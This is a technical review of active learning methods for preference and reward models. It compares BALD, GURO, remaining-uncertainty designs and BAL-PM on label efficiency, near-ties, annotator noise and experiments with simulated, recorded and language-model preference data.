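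The same preference shortens the plateau in the earlier example with groups of items. GURO also selects between-group pairs first, because the learner is so uncertain about them, but it starts selecting within-group pairs after about 40 questions, compared with 320 for BALD. By question 320, about 215 of its questions would have been within groups, and the expected ordering error would be about 6%, compared with 10% under BALD and 5% for a learner that used only within-group questions.

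Among pairs whose features differ in a single fixed direction, GURO's score peaks at a gap of about 1.54, where 82% of annotators agree, while BALD's peaks at 2.4, where 92% agree. GURO's advantage comes from how it chooses between directions. Preferring a smaller gap within one direction does not by itself improve the ordering, because the order of all these pairs depends on the sign of one weight, and an answer at 82% agreement gives about a fifth less information about that weight than an answer at 92%.

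### Designing for the sign of the gap

GURO does not directly account for whether a pair's order is already certain, but Zhao and Jun build their method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* around this question. They calculate a confidence interval for each pair's gap. The learner can be confident of the order if the interval excludes zero, however wide it is, but even a narrow interval leaves the order in doubt if it includes zero.

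The theory starts with a learner that is given the true gaps, g, and has to divide its labels among the pairs. It should minimize the largest value of s/|g|. G-optimal design, a classical method used in some earlier work on RLHF, minimizes the largest variance and ignores |g|, so it penalizes a wide interval even when that interval is far from zero.

The bound behind GURO gives nearly the same objective if each pair keeps its own margin Δ. The exponent in α depends on Δ divided by p(1 − p)s. For a near-tie, Δ is about |g|/4 and p(1 − p) is about 1/4, so the ratio is about |g|/s. Bergström and colleagues replace these margins with a single worst-case value, which removes the information about which pairs are already in order.

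A real learner does not know the gaps, so Zhao and Jun estimate them in rounds. After a warm-up phase, each round drops the pairs whose estimated gap is above a threshold, then halves the threshold and concentrates on the pairs that remain. At the end, the learner asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final model only to the new answers, because Zhao and Jun's confidence interval is valid only when earlier answers have not influenced the choice of questions.

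They prove that, with high probability, the final model orders every pair correctly. To find the main term in the number of labels, divide one label's worth of information among the pairs, and let s be the resulting standard deviation of the estimate of a pair's gap g. The main term is the largest s²/g² over all pairs, under the division that makes this value smallest. They also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. Their main term is at most 1.4 times the corresponding term in the lower bound if no gap exceeds 2.2, and at most 13 times if gaps reach 4.6. This comparison leaves out logarithmic factors and the warm-up. For 10 features and 1,000 pairs at 95% confidence, the formula for the warm-up alone gives more than two million labels.

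Their second method is much simpler. It selects the pair with the largest "remaining uncertainty", which is the half-width of the confidence interval minus the size of the estimated gap. The half-width must shrink by this amount before the interval excludes zero. With 2s as the half-width, the three pairs in the table score 0.4 for A, −1.4 for B and 0.1 for C. The method selects A, as GURO does, but it also excludes B. In the example with groups, it would select within-group pairs from the first query.

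Zhao and Jun illustrate the benefit with d pairs that share no features. One pair has a small gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A method based on G-optimal design divides its labels almost evenly, so every pair receives about as many as the near-tie needs, and the total grows as d/ε². The total for a method based on remaining uncertainty grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

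GURO would not do much better than G-optimal design in this example. Its formula implies that the near-tie would receive only 27% more labels than each of the other pairs, while BALD would give all pairs the same number. GURO moves many labels away from clear pairs only when those pairs are very lopsided. If the other gaps were 4.6 instead of 1, the near-tie would receive about 25 times as many labels as each of the other pairs.

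### Designs that favour moderate gaps

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton apply their determinant criterion to a whole batch of comparisons. The criterion favours moderate gaps over both near-ties and obvious pairs, through the same trade-off between distance and agreement that gives BALD its peak. *Active Reward Modeling*, the 2025 conference version, describes the ideal pairs as neither too obvious nor too subtle.

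The determinant is also larger when information is spread across the model's weights. Suppose a model has two weights and the learner can collect ten units of information. If all ten concern the first weight, the determinant is 10 × 0 = 0. If five concern each weight, it is 5 × 5 = 25. In a two-dimensional test problem, Shen and colleagues found that their design often compared many points with the same anchor point. Entropy sampling compared points with similar rewards. A third rule, which selects the largest predicted difference, compared extreme points with many others. Shen and colleagues liken such comparisons to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

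The method can be applied to a neural reward model by treating the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features and its last layer as θ. A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier labels before calculating the determinant. Without this step, a batch might repeat information the learner already has.

Finding the best batch exactly is intractable, so the method gives each candidate pair a weight and scores the pair by how fast the determinant changes with that weight. This score is proportional to p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the information that all the candidates would provide together, and it has the same form as BALD's p(1 − p)s². The approximation scores each pair separately, so two nearly identical pairs could both enter the batch, which loses some of the variety that the determinant was meant to encourage.

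The design also depends on the weights the learner is trying to estimate. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) calls such designs "locally" optimal, meaning optimal for one set of parameter values. For example, if a learner's estimate of a weight is half the true value, a pair it believes to have the ideal gap of 2.4 really has a gap of 4.8. A label on this pair would provide only 42% of the information from the best pair in that direction.

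The argument for moderate gaps is about learning parameters, so the design may stop making progress on ordering error for the same reason as BALD.

### What it costs to order a near-tie

Zhao and Jun's method starts from the intuition that near-ties are ambiguous and therefore informative. However, each answer about a near-tie says very little about which item is better. Suppose that a share p of annotators prefer the better item and that n of them answer independently. The share observed has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the majority to be right with 95% probability, p − 0.5 must be about 1.64 of these standard deviations. Solving for n gives

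n ≈ 2.7p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

The last column of the table uses the Skywork-Reward-V2 estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label.

| Share preferring the better item | Reward gap | Labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 14 | $1.40 to $10 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 65 | $6.50 to $46 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 268 | $27 to $188 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 6,800 | $680 to $4,700 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | – |

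Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, the same 1/ε² scaling as in Zhao and Jun's result. Their theorem and the bound behind GURO both assume no exact ties.

Whether a near-tie is worth this many labels depends on the learner's goal. If the learner must order every pair correctly, as Zhao and Jun require, it cannot skip the hardest one. If it wants the lowest average ordering error for a fixed number of labels, it may do better to skip the hardest pairs. The 268 labels that settle one pair at 55% would settle 19 pairs at 70%, and each of those pairs counts as much towards ordering error as the harder one. Jayasinghe and colleagues make a similar point with an example of five items, where the learner knows that A and B are the best two but not which of them is better. That pair has the highest entropy, but it is only one of ten, so comparing A and B again may do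 little to improve the overall ranking.

The calculation treats each pair on its own, so it overstates the number of labels needed when pairs share features. Suppose two answers differ only slightly in length, with a gap of 0.2. The learner could ask 268 people about them. But if it can find two answers that differ only in length, by five times as much, the gap is 1 and about 10 labels are enough to learn whether people prefer longer answers. If the linear model is right, this also gives the order of the original pair and of every other pair that differs only in length. Asking about pairs with larger gaps may therefore be the way to order near-ties with the fewest labels.

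This shortcut fails when the features miss what distinguishes the items. Bergström and colleagues address this with a hybrid model, which adds a separate parameter for each item to the weighted sum of features. The learner can then correct the order of individual items, but what it learns about one item's parameter doesn't help it place items it has never compared, including new ones. Near-ties again take many labels to resolve.

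Noise also limits how many labels a learner can save by choosing uncertain examples. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018) studied logistic regression with uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples whose predicted class is least certain. Data efficiency was the number of labels random selection needed divided by the number uncertainty sampling needed to reach the same accuracy. Across 21 datasets, it had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the final model's error rate. The paper also proved that, for a variant of uncertainty sampling, data efficiency eventually comes within a constant factor of that inverse. If the pattern holds for preferences, data efficiency on a task where the best model correctly predicts 70% of individual answers might be about a sixth of that on a task where it correctly predicts 95%. This comparison is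 rough because the constant may differ between tasks, and because the error rate counts wrong predictions of noisy answers, not items in the wrong order.

The intended use of the model also matters, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal answers does little harm if a developer only wants the best of several. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) analyses a sampling scheme that concentrates on comparisons involving answers the current policy is likely to give. With ten possible answers, one of which the policy gives 90% of the time, each pair that includes this answer has about a 10% chance of selection, compared with 2.2% under uniform sampling. Zhao and Jun object to judging a reward model only by its top choice, since a model that finds the best of three answers may still confuse the second and third. Bergström and colleagues show that a method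 ideal for finding the best items can be arbitrarily bad at ordering the rest. Both are good reasons to care about the full order, but neither shows that every near-tie is worth labelling hundreds of times.

### When the split is not a near-tie

So far, a near-even split has meant a small gap. If it comes from careless answering instead, rules that favour near-ties may waste labels. Suppose that the earlier reliable and noisy pairs, which have the same true gap of 2.2 but 90% and 55% agreement, share no features. A learner that assumes equal reliability will mistake the noisy pair for a near-tie. In the long run, GURO would give the noisy pair nearly three times as many labels as the reliable one, while BALD would give both the same number. Remaining uncertainty would soon drop the reliable pair and keep labelling the noisy one until its interval excluded zero. The learner would probably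 get the order right, because most careless annotators still choose the better item, but it would use 268 labels when a few careful answers might have been enough.

An even split between groups with opposite views is worse for a rule designed to settle every sign. The average preference is zero, so the confidence interval will usually keep including zero however many people answer. Suppose one of 100 unrelated pairs is split in this way and the rest have a gap of 1. Once the other 99 are in order, a rule based on remaining uncertainty would use almost all the remaining labels on the split pair. GURO would give that pair only about 1.3% of the labels, because its score falls as s falls, whether or not the sign is clear. The same property makes GURO slow in Zhao and Jun's example.

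Like BALD, GURO may never select a pair if the features leave out what people disagree about. If the two answers have identical features, for example, s is zero and so is GURO's score for the pair. Adding a parameter for each item makes s positive, but the model still gives each item only one score, so it cannot represent two groups that rank the items in opposite orders.

Even a clear majority of labels may be hard to interpret. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives each user their own reward gap and averages the resulting choice probabilities. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer A, with a gap of 0.5, and 40% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 3. The first group often answers against its preference because the gap is small, while the second rarely does. A would win only 39% of comparisons, even though most users prefer it. With more labels, the learner would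 become increasingly certain that B should rank first, which may or may not be the order the developers want.

A single person can also be torn. Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference from conflict in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent because they have no reason to favour either, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers is conflicted because they have strong reasons on both sides. A forced choice doesn't record this difference, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both kinds of indecision as noise around a small difference in utility.

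In simulations that used BALD to select questions, Flanigan and Si varied how simulated people answered when they were undecided. Some answered at random, some had a fixed bias, and others followed their highest-ranked priority. When this behavior differed from the learner's assumptions, accuracy fell a lot on some measures and modestly on others. Letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when they did not specify whether they were indifferent or conflicted. This option may help more than a better acquisition rule when hundreds of people would otherwise have to break a tie.

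## Controlled tests with simulated, recorded and live answers

In theory, BALD should outperform rules such as entropy sampling when unpredictable answers carry little information, and GURO should outperform BALD when near-ties cause most of the remaining ordering error. Small experiments, mainly from three studies, support both predictions, but none of the three compared entropy sampling, BALD and GURO on the same task.

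### Classification with a block of noisy labels

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD mostly on classification. A Gaussian process model learned to separate two classes, and the learner chose which points to label from a fixed pool. The comparison included random selection, entropy sampling and query by committee, which draws several models from the posterior, has each vote for a class and selects the point with the most even vote.

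The first of the three artificial datasets had the block of noisy points on the class boundary, the second had a block of uninformative points far from the boundary, and the third split each class into separate regions. On the first dataset, query by committee did badly for much the same reason as entropy sampling. Its votes don't reflect how confident each model is, so two models that predict 48% and 52% split as evenly as two that predict 5% and 95%. BALD would give the first case a score of about 0.001 bits and the second about 0.71 bits.

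Across all the classification experiments, which included eight standard real-world datasets, Houlsby and colleagues counted how many more labels each method needed than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance available from the whole pool. The closest method needed a median of 1.4 more labels, but it took far more computing time and required the test points in advance. Entropy sampling and query by committee usually needed only a few more labels than BALD. Houlsby and colleagues do not say how many runs they averaged, so it is hard to judge how much of these small differences is due to chance.

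BALD also beat random selection on the three preference datasets, though on one of them it did poorly for the first few questions. Houlsby and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, because they had fixed its settings in advance, and they suggest choosing the first few questions at random.

### Easy questions about robot behaviour

Choosing questions because their answers are unpredictable may also produce questions that people can't answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied this in robots that learn what a user wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. They compared information gain, which has the same formula as BALD, with volume removal, a popular rule that chooses questions to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. With two options, volume removal ranks questions by how close the averaged prediction is to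 50%, exactly as entropy sampling does.

Suppose a user's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 m/s. Volume removal would have the user choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. The answer would halve the range if the user could tell the two apart, but most people couldn't. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical movements is an optimal question under volume removal. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the best question is hard to find, so the search tends to stop at a different one.

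Their simulations covered four tasks: an abstract linear system, a self-driving car, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. For each task they drew 100 reward functions at random and simulated answers with the Bradley-Terry model. The learner chose its questions from a set of 500,000. They measured alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and 100 draws from the posterior. Alignment is 1 when the learner has found the weights exactly.

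Information gain learned faster on all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers (choices of the option with the lower true reward) than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Much of the difference in wrong answers therefore came from volume removal selecting hard questions, and less from information gain selecting unusually easy ones.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested an "about equal" option, which their simulated users chose 46% of the time when the two movements were equally good. The option sped up learning under both rules, and information gain still performed better. On three of the four tasks, part of the benefit came from the information in the "about equal" answers themselves, which fits Flanigan and Si's finding that it helps to let people say they are undecided.

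In the live study, 15 people did the car and tossing tasks on a screen and 12 worked with a physical robot arm. In each task, they answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two on-screen tasks, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart. At the end of these two tasks, participants saw one movement optimized for each learned reward function and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

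This last result is the most persuasive because it does not depend on the learner's assumptions about how people answer. However, the samples were small. Participants had also ranked the features in plain language beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so ordinary annotators might be noisier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports a comparison with the same four environments, number of questions per user and outcome, so it adds little independent evidence.

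### Ordering X-rays by age

BALD's plateau appears in an experiment in which Bergström and colleagues had learners order 200 chest X-rays by patient age. They reduced each image to 35 features with a neural network followed by principal component analysis (PCA), then took the "true" scores from a linear model fitted to the patients' real ages. To simulate the answers, they multiplied the difference between two scores by 0.1 and applied the Bradley-Terry formula. With ages in years, the simulated answers match the order of the scores 73% of the time when the predicted ages differ by ten years, and 52.5% of the time when they differ by one. The learners used the same kind of linear model, so no relevant features were missing.

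Each run lasted 2,000 comparisons, about a tenth of the number of possible pairs, and the results are averages over 100 runs. GURO and BayesGURO performed about equally well, and both ordered the images better than BALD, uniform random selection and CoLSTIM, a rule designed to find the best items. BALD's error fell about as fast as GURO's at first, then levelled off. Bergström and colleagues show this in a graph but give no figures for when the plateau began or how much higher BALD's error was.

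They also tested NormMin, a version of GURO without the factor p(1 − p). NormMin selects the pair whose gap is most uncertain, regardless of how much annotators would disagree. It did worse than GURO and apparently worse than uniform selection. The methods ranked in a similar order in a smaller simulation with 100 invented items and 10 features, averaged over 50 runs.

Bergström and colleagues tested performance on unseen items by training the learners on the youngest half of 300 X-rays and evaluating them on the oldest half. Every method ordered the older group less well, but error increased least for GURO and BayesGURO. A method that ordered both groups badly could also show a small increase, so this result favors the two methods only in combination with their low error on the training images.

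### Answers recorded from people

The other three tasks used existing human comparisons.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Features | Recorded answers | Answers per possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageClarity | Which image is more distorted | 100 | 63 | 27,730 | 5.6 |
| WiscAds | Which political advertisement is more negative | 935 | 162 | 9,528 | 0.02 |
| IMDB-WIKI-SbS | Which person looks older | 6,072 | 75 | 110,349 | 0.006 |

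A learner could query only pairs with a recorded answer and use each answer only once. Bergström and colleagues held back 10% of the comparisons and measured how often the model predicted the wrong winner. This error can't fall to zero, because the held-back answers are noisy too. They averaged the results over 100 runs for the first two datasets and 10 for the third.

On ImageClarity, the choice of selection rule made only a modest difference. On the other two datasets, all the models that relied on features alone improved quickly and then levelled off, under every selection rule. Bergström and colleagues conclude that the features were good enough to order the items roughly but not finely. BALD levelled off at a higher error than GURO and even uniform selection, so it seems to have had another problem besides the limited features.

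The hybrid model, which adds a parameter for each item, avoided the shared plateau and reduced BALD's disadvantage. Bergström and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters led the model to attribute more of its errors to its own uncertainty, so BALD avoided fewer noisy pairs. BALD showed signs of falling behind again near the end of the IMDB-WIKI-SbS runs. GURO was never worse than the other methods on this measure.

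Another test added 3,072 new faces after 10,000 comparisons among the first 3,000 faces. Error hardly rose for models based on features, rose moderately for hybrid models and rose sharply for TrueSkill, a rating system that ignores features. This result supports using features more than it supports any particular acquisition rule.

Some of the results depend on how the methods are scored. When Bergström and colleagues instead compared each method's ordering with one fitted to all the recorded answers, TrueSkill eventually overtook the feature-based methods on WiscAds and IMDB-WIKI-SbS. They argue that this measure favours methods that resemble the fitting procedure. To show this, they gave the learners only 1,000 of the ImageClarity comparisons. TrueSkill seemed to beat GURO after about 350 comparisons when both were scored against an ordering fitted to the same 1,000, but GURO ended up closer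 to the ordering fitted to all 27,730. ImageClarity also has a known true order, because its creators applied the distortion in measured amounts, and results against that order were similar to those on held-back answers.

The recorded data also limit what an acquisition rule can do. Bergström and colleagues argue that BALD suffers because a learner may need several comparisons of an uncertain pair to get its order right. But in WiscAds and IMDB-WIKI-SbS, most pairs have no recorded answer and few can have more than one, so a learner could gather more evidence about a pair only by asking about similar ones. The choice of rule made the least difference on ImageClarity, the only dataset with several answers per pair. Bergström and colleagues acknowledge that limited data make different rules' choices more similar, and they call for tests in which annotators answer live.

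### What caused BALD's plateau?

Bergström and colleagues say that BALD levelled off in the X-ray experiment "most likely as a result of actively avoiding comparisons with high aleatoric uncertainty". They don't test this interpretation directly. A simple test would have been to report which pairs each rule selected and how evenly annotators would have split on them.

The poor result for NormMin is indirect support. BALD ranks pairs approximately by √(p(1 − p)) × s, where s is the standard deviation of the gap. This is halfway between NormMin, which ranks by s alone, and GURO, which ranks by p(1 − p) × s. If leaving out the noise factor p(1 − p) does a lot of harm, BALD's weaker version of it could plausibly do some harm too.

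BayesGURO is the cleanest comparison with BALD because it uses the same prior, approximate posterior and updates. Both rely on the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. In a test on one dataset, Houlsby and colleagues found that choosing points this way lost about 40% of the information available from the best point, compared with about 7% for a more accurate approximation. A poor approximation might therefore have worsened BALD's results, but BayesGURO did well with the same one. The experiments with recorded answers lack this control because they compare BALD only with GURO, which also fits its model differently.

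A numerical error is another possible cause. Bergström and colleagues replace the entropy curve with a bell-shaped curve to score pairs quickly, as Houlsby and colleagues had done. This approximation is accurate to within 0.003 bits in the original model, which uses a slightly different function to convert gaps to probabilities. With the logistic function, the error reaches 0.08 bits at a gap of 3.4, where 97% of annotators agree. The bell curve is too low there, so the formula underestimates the noise and would give such a pair a score of 0.08 bits even if the learner had nothing left to learn about it. A near-tie would outscore that pair only if the standard deviation of the near-tie's gap were above about 0.7. The last line of the published derivation also omits a factor of 2 from an exponent. If the code did the same, the error would reach nearly 0.3 bits.

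Under either explanation, BALD selects too many clear pairs, but the rule itself is at fault only under the first. With exact scores, the learner should eventually return to the near-ties, but the spurious 0.08 bits would never shrink, so the plateau might not end.

Repeating the X-ray experiment with scores calculated from posterior samples would help separate the two explanations. Bıyık and colleagues calculate information gain this way, as do Flanigan and Si, who note that the estimates converge to the exact BALD scores as the number of samples grows, provided the samples represent the posterior well. The code for the X-ray experiment is public, so readers could also check the formula.

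### Follow-ups from 2026

The evidence for the plateau still seems to come from the experiments by Bergström and colleagues, and recent work mostly addresses related questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends information gain to neural reward models. Sampling all the weights of a large network takes a lot of computation, so the method tracks uncertainty in a much smaller set of directions and updates its estimate after each answer. On simulated control tasks, it predicted preferences at least as well as four other Bayesian methods with the same number of labels. The main comparison is between ways of estimating the posterior, so it doesn't show whether information gain later stalls.

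*UBP2* (2026), a paper on planning for robots that learn from preferences, compared several ways to select pairs. On a door-opening task, entropy-based selection had the lowest average success rate, 0.1%. This agrees with the results on volume removal, but one task in a larger system is weak evidence about entropy-based selection itself.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* reports that its two methods, which concentrate on pairs whose order is still in doubt, needed fewer labels than existing methods on synthetic and real data. This result supports querying near-ties when the goal is to order every pair, but it is not a replication of BALD's plateau.

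### Why both sets of results can hold

In studies by Houlsby, Bıyık and their colleagues, BALD beat rules that treat all unpredictability as a reason to ask. Bergström and colleagues found that GURO, which also considers epistemic uncertainty but gives noisy pairs more weight than BALD does, can beat BALD at ordering. Like BALD, GURO would avoid the worst of the robot questions, because it gives two identical movements a score of zero.

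The studies' goals also differ, though they overlap. Houlsby and colleagues measured predictive accuracy, Bıyık and colleagues measured how close the learner was to the true weights, and Bergström and colleagues measured the ordering. If feature differences vary equally in all directions, a linear model's ordering error is the angle between the true and estimated weights, divided by 180 degrees. Raising the cosine of that angle from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the ordering error from about 10% to 4.5%, though the gain would look small on a graph of alignment. PCA usually produces features with very unequal spread, so a weight that makes little difference to most pairs may determine the order of the closest ones, as in the earlier example with groups of items.

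The noise had different sources in the three studies. Labels from Houlsby and colleagues' noisy block gave little information about the rest of the data. In the robot tasks, the learner had 500,000 questions to choose from, so it could usually replace a hard one with an easy one about the same weights. In the X-ray task, the noise came from small gaps between the items in a pair, and the order of those items counted towards the final error. None of the studies tested GURO on data like the noisy block, where it would probably use more labels than BALD before moving on.

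The number of answers may matter most. The car and tossing tasks had four features each, so 15 live answers came to about four per weight. The X-ray runs had 2,000 answers for 35 weights, or about 57 per weight, and early in those runs BALD performed about as well as GURO. The live robot study may therefore have ended before any difference between the two rules could appear.

Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule that makes sense for short sessions, which is to stop when the best remaining question would yield too little information to justify asking it. In a long ordering task, this rule could make a plateau in the error permanent. Suppose, in the example with groups, that a question must yield at least 0.005 bits to justify asking it. Within-group questions score only 0.002 bits, so the learner would stop before asking any of them, and the ordering error would stay at 10%.

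### What Bradley-Terry annotators leave out

The simulated annotators in the X-ray and robot experiments have one set of true weights, and their noise depends only on the reward gap. Every high-disagreement pair is therefore a near-tie, which matches GURO's assumption that noise means two items are close. The simulations can't show how a selection rule should handle disagreement that arises because people are careless, miss an important difference that is hard to see, or want different things.

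Simulated answers are also independent of each other, so a learner that asks a Bradley-Terry annotator about the same near-tie 100 times gets 100 separate pieces of evidence. A real user would probably remember the first answer and repeat it, or lose patience. Repeated questions may therefore settle near-ties better in simulation than in practice, particularly when the learner has only one person to ask.

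Another problem with simulated tests is that the learner's model of the annotator is correct, so simulated users do find a question easy when information gain predicts they will. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the accuracy of this model, and their live study provides some reassurance.

The recorded datasets provide the only such check for ordering, and it is partial. Annotators may misjudge which image is more distorted or which person is older, but they are unlikely to disagree because they hold opposite values. Political advertisements leave more room for real differences of opinion, since supporters of opposing candidates may disagree about what counts as negative. Even for the advertisements, the tests scored predictions of single answers, which cannot show whether people are divided or merely unsure.

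## Experiments on language-model preference data

In tests on language-model data, the items are texts, the pool can hold tens of thousands of pairs, and the learner is a neural network whose posterior can't be calculated exactly. On the most-studied dataset, BALD did no better than choosing pairs at random. One possible reason is that BALD neglects noisy pairs, the suspected cause of the plateau on ordering tasks, but the evidence points more strongly to repetitive batches and poor uncertainty estimates.

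### No gain over random selection

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an existing dataset, TL;DR, in which human annotators had chosen the better of two machine-written summaries of a Reddit post. The learner could request labels for 4,096 of the 92,858 training pairs. For each label, it drew 16 pairs at random and picked the one with the highest score.

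The learner estimated its uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models. Each model started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with 417 million parameters, then received a new final layer with random weights and trained on its own random half of the labels. The learner treated differences between the models' predicted probabilities for a pair as epistemic uncertainty.

Gleave and Irving compared random selection with three rules. Uncertainty sampling chose the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, as entropy sampling does. Thompson sampling picked an ensemble member at random and chose the pair that member gave the highest reward. The variance rule chose the pair whose predicted probability varied most between ensemble members. Over five runs, none of the rules significantly beat random selection, either on other Reddit posts or on news articles.

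Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because some pairs are much noisier than others, so noise outweighs the epistemic part of the score. That can't explain why the variance rule failed, so they tested the ensemble itself. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. If an ensemble's uncertainty is accurate, its members should differ most on the pairs where its prediction is furthest from the truth. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving think that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar.

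The correlation of 0.36 is hard to interpret because even a perfect uncertainty estimate gives only the likely size of an error. If the true standard deviation on a typical pair were about 1.6 times larger or smaller than average, a perfect estimate would have a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the errors. The ensemble may still have been poor, but 0.36 is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

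The selection rules also could not differ much in accuracy in this experiment. A model of this size trained on all 92,858 labels matched only about 62% of the test labels, and guessing would match 50%. Differences between rules after 4,096 labels had to fall within that range of about 12 percentage points, and five runs could easily be too few to detect a small one.

### Repetitive batches and BAL-PM

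Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested BALD on the same data with much larger language models. BALD again did no better than random selection on Reddit posts.

They blame redundancy within BALD's batches. Retraining after every answer is impractical at this scale, so their learner requested 320 labels at a time. BALD scores each pair as if it were the only one the learner would label, so pairs that would teach the learner the same thing can all score highly. Only about 70% of the prompts in BALD's batches were distinct. In the first batch, BALD sometimes chose more than ten pairs of summaries of the same post.

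Their own rule, BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), adds a term for the diversity of the prompts:

BAL-PM = BALD + β × [log D − ψ(n + 1)]

The language model turns each prompt into a vector, so that similar prompts lie close together. D is twice the distance from a prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour, counting both labelled and unlabelled prompts, and n is the number of already chosen prompts within D/2 of it. The digamma function, ψ, grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt therefore scores highly if it has few close neighbours, and its score falls when the learner chooses a prompt near it. The learner fills a batch one pair at a time and updates n after each choice, but keeps the BALD scores fixed until the next round of training.

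Melo and colleagues set β to 0.01. After the learner chooses a pair, the score of every other pair with the same prompt drops by 0.01 nats. This penalty is large, since it equals the entire BALD score of an evenly split pair whose gap has a standard deviation of 0.28. A second choice with that prompt lowers the remaining pairs' scores by another 0.005 nats.

The pool was the same 92,858 labelled pairs, which cover about 14,000 distinct prompts. The ensemble consisted of small networks, called adapters, on top of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The language model stayed fixed, so it had to process each text only once. The learner retrained the adapters from scratch after each batch and acquired about 24,000 labels in total. Melo and colleagues scored the result by average log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the answers annotators chose.

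BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM). All the training labels came from Reddit, and the news articles were used only for testing. BALD also beat random selection on the articles, but BAL-PM did better than BALD as the number of labels grew. With language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts, while BALD still gave no reduction.

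### Epistemic or total uncertainty

Melo and colleagues also tried replacing the BALD term with the entropy of the averaged prediction, which counts both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, while keeping the diversity term. The original version, which counts only epistemic uncertainty, clearly did better on both test sets. They attribute this to label noise, since annotators in datasets like these typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

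This result counts against simply seeking out high-disagreement pairs, since the learner may have little left to learn about many of them.

β balances diversity against BALD scores, but entropy has a different scale. If β stayed at 0.01, the diversity term would still have had some influence, because entropy is so flat near 50% that the learner would choose a pair predicted at 57% over one at 50% to avoid reusing a prompt. The change of scale therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

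The comparison also doesn't show whether BALD gives noisy pairs too little weight, because entropy, unlike the scores of GURO and BayesGURO, doesn't account for how much the learner already knows. Using BayesGURO's score, the variance of the predicted probability, in BAL-PM would be a more direct test and would require changing only one term in the public code.

### Why BALD did no better than random selection

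Rough arithmetic suggests that redundancy could explain the result on Reddit posts. A saving of 33% means that one label chosen by BAL-PM was worth about 1.5 random labels. Suppose that a BALD label was also worth 1.5 random labels when its prompt was distinct, and nothing when it repeated a prompt. With 70% distinct prompts, an average BALD label would be worth 1.05 random labels, which would be hard to distinguish from random selection. But both assumptions favor this explanation. Another pair of summaries of the same post can still teach the learner something, and part of BAL-PM's gain came from choosing more varied prompts than random selection does.

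Redundancy explains Gleave and Irving's earlier failure less well. They drew 16 new candidates for each label, so several pairs about one post would rarely have come up close together. Poor uncertainty estimates are a more likely cause. In BAL-PM, by contrast, the adapters' uncertainty estimates must have been at least somewhat useful, because the method did worse when Melo and colleagues removed the BALD term.

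The evidence that BALD did poorly because it passed over noisy pairs is weaker. Melo and colleagues describe the earlier study's variance rule as equivalent to BALD, but it has the same formula as BayesGURO, so an aleatoric-aware rule failed on these data too. BALD and BayesGURO also score pairs similarly when most predictions are close to 50%. BALD divides the variance by 2p(1 − p), which strongly favors only the pairs with the clearest predicted preference. Compared with a pair at 50% and the same variance, a pair at 62% scores only 6% higher, and a pair at 75% scores a third higher.

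Log-likelihood also suits BALD as a measure of success. A pair's BALD score equals the expected loss in log-likelihood on that pair, under the learner's posterior, from not knowing θ. Predicting the wrong majority on a near-tie barely affects log-likelihood. If 52% of people prefer one summary and the model predicts 48%, the loss is only 0.003 nats. A model trained with BALD could therefore have mispredicted the majority on many near-ties without a visible effect on this measure, but that would not explain why BALD failed to beat random selection.

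Separating the three explanations would take an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant batches | Allow only one pair per prompt in each batch | BALD overtakes random selection |
| Poor uncertainty estimates | Replace the ensemble with a more accurate posterior | BALD overtakes random selection even with repeated prompts |
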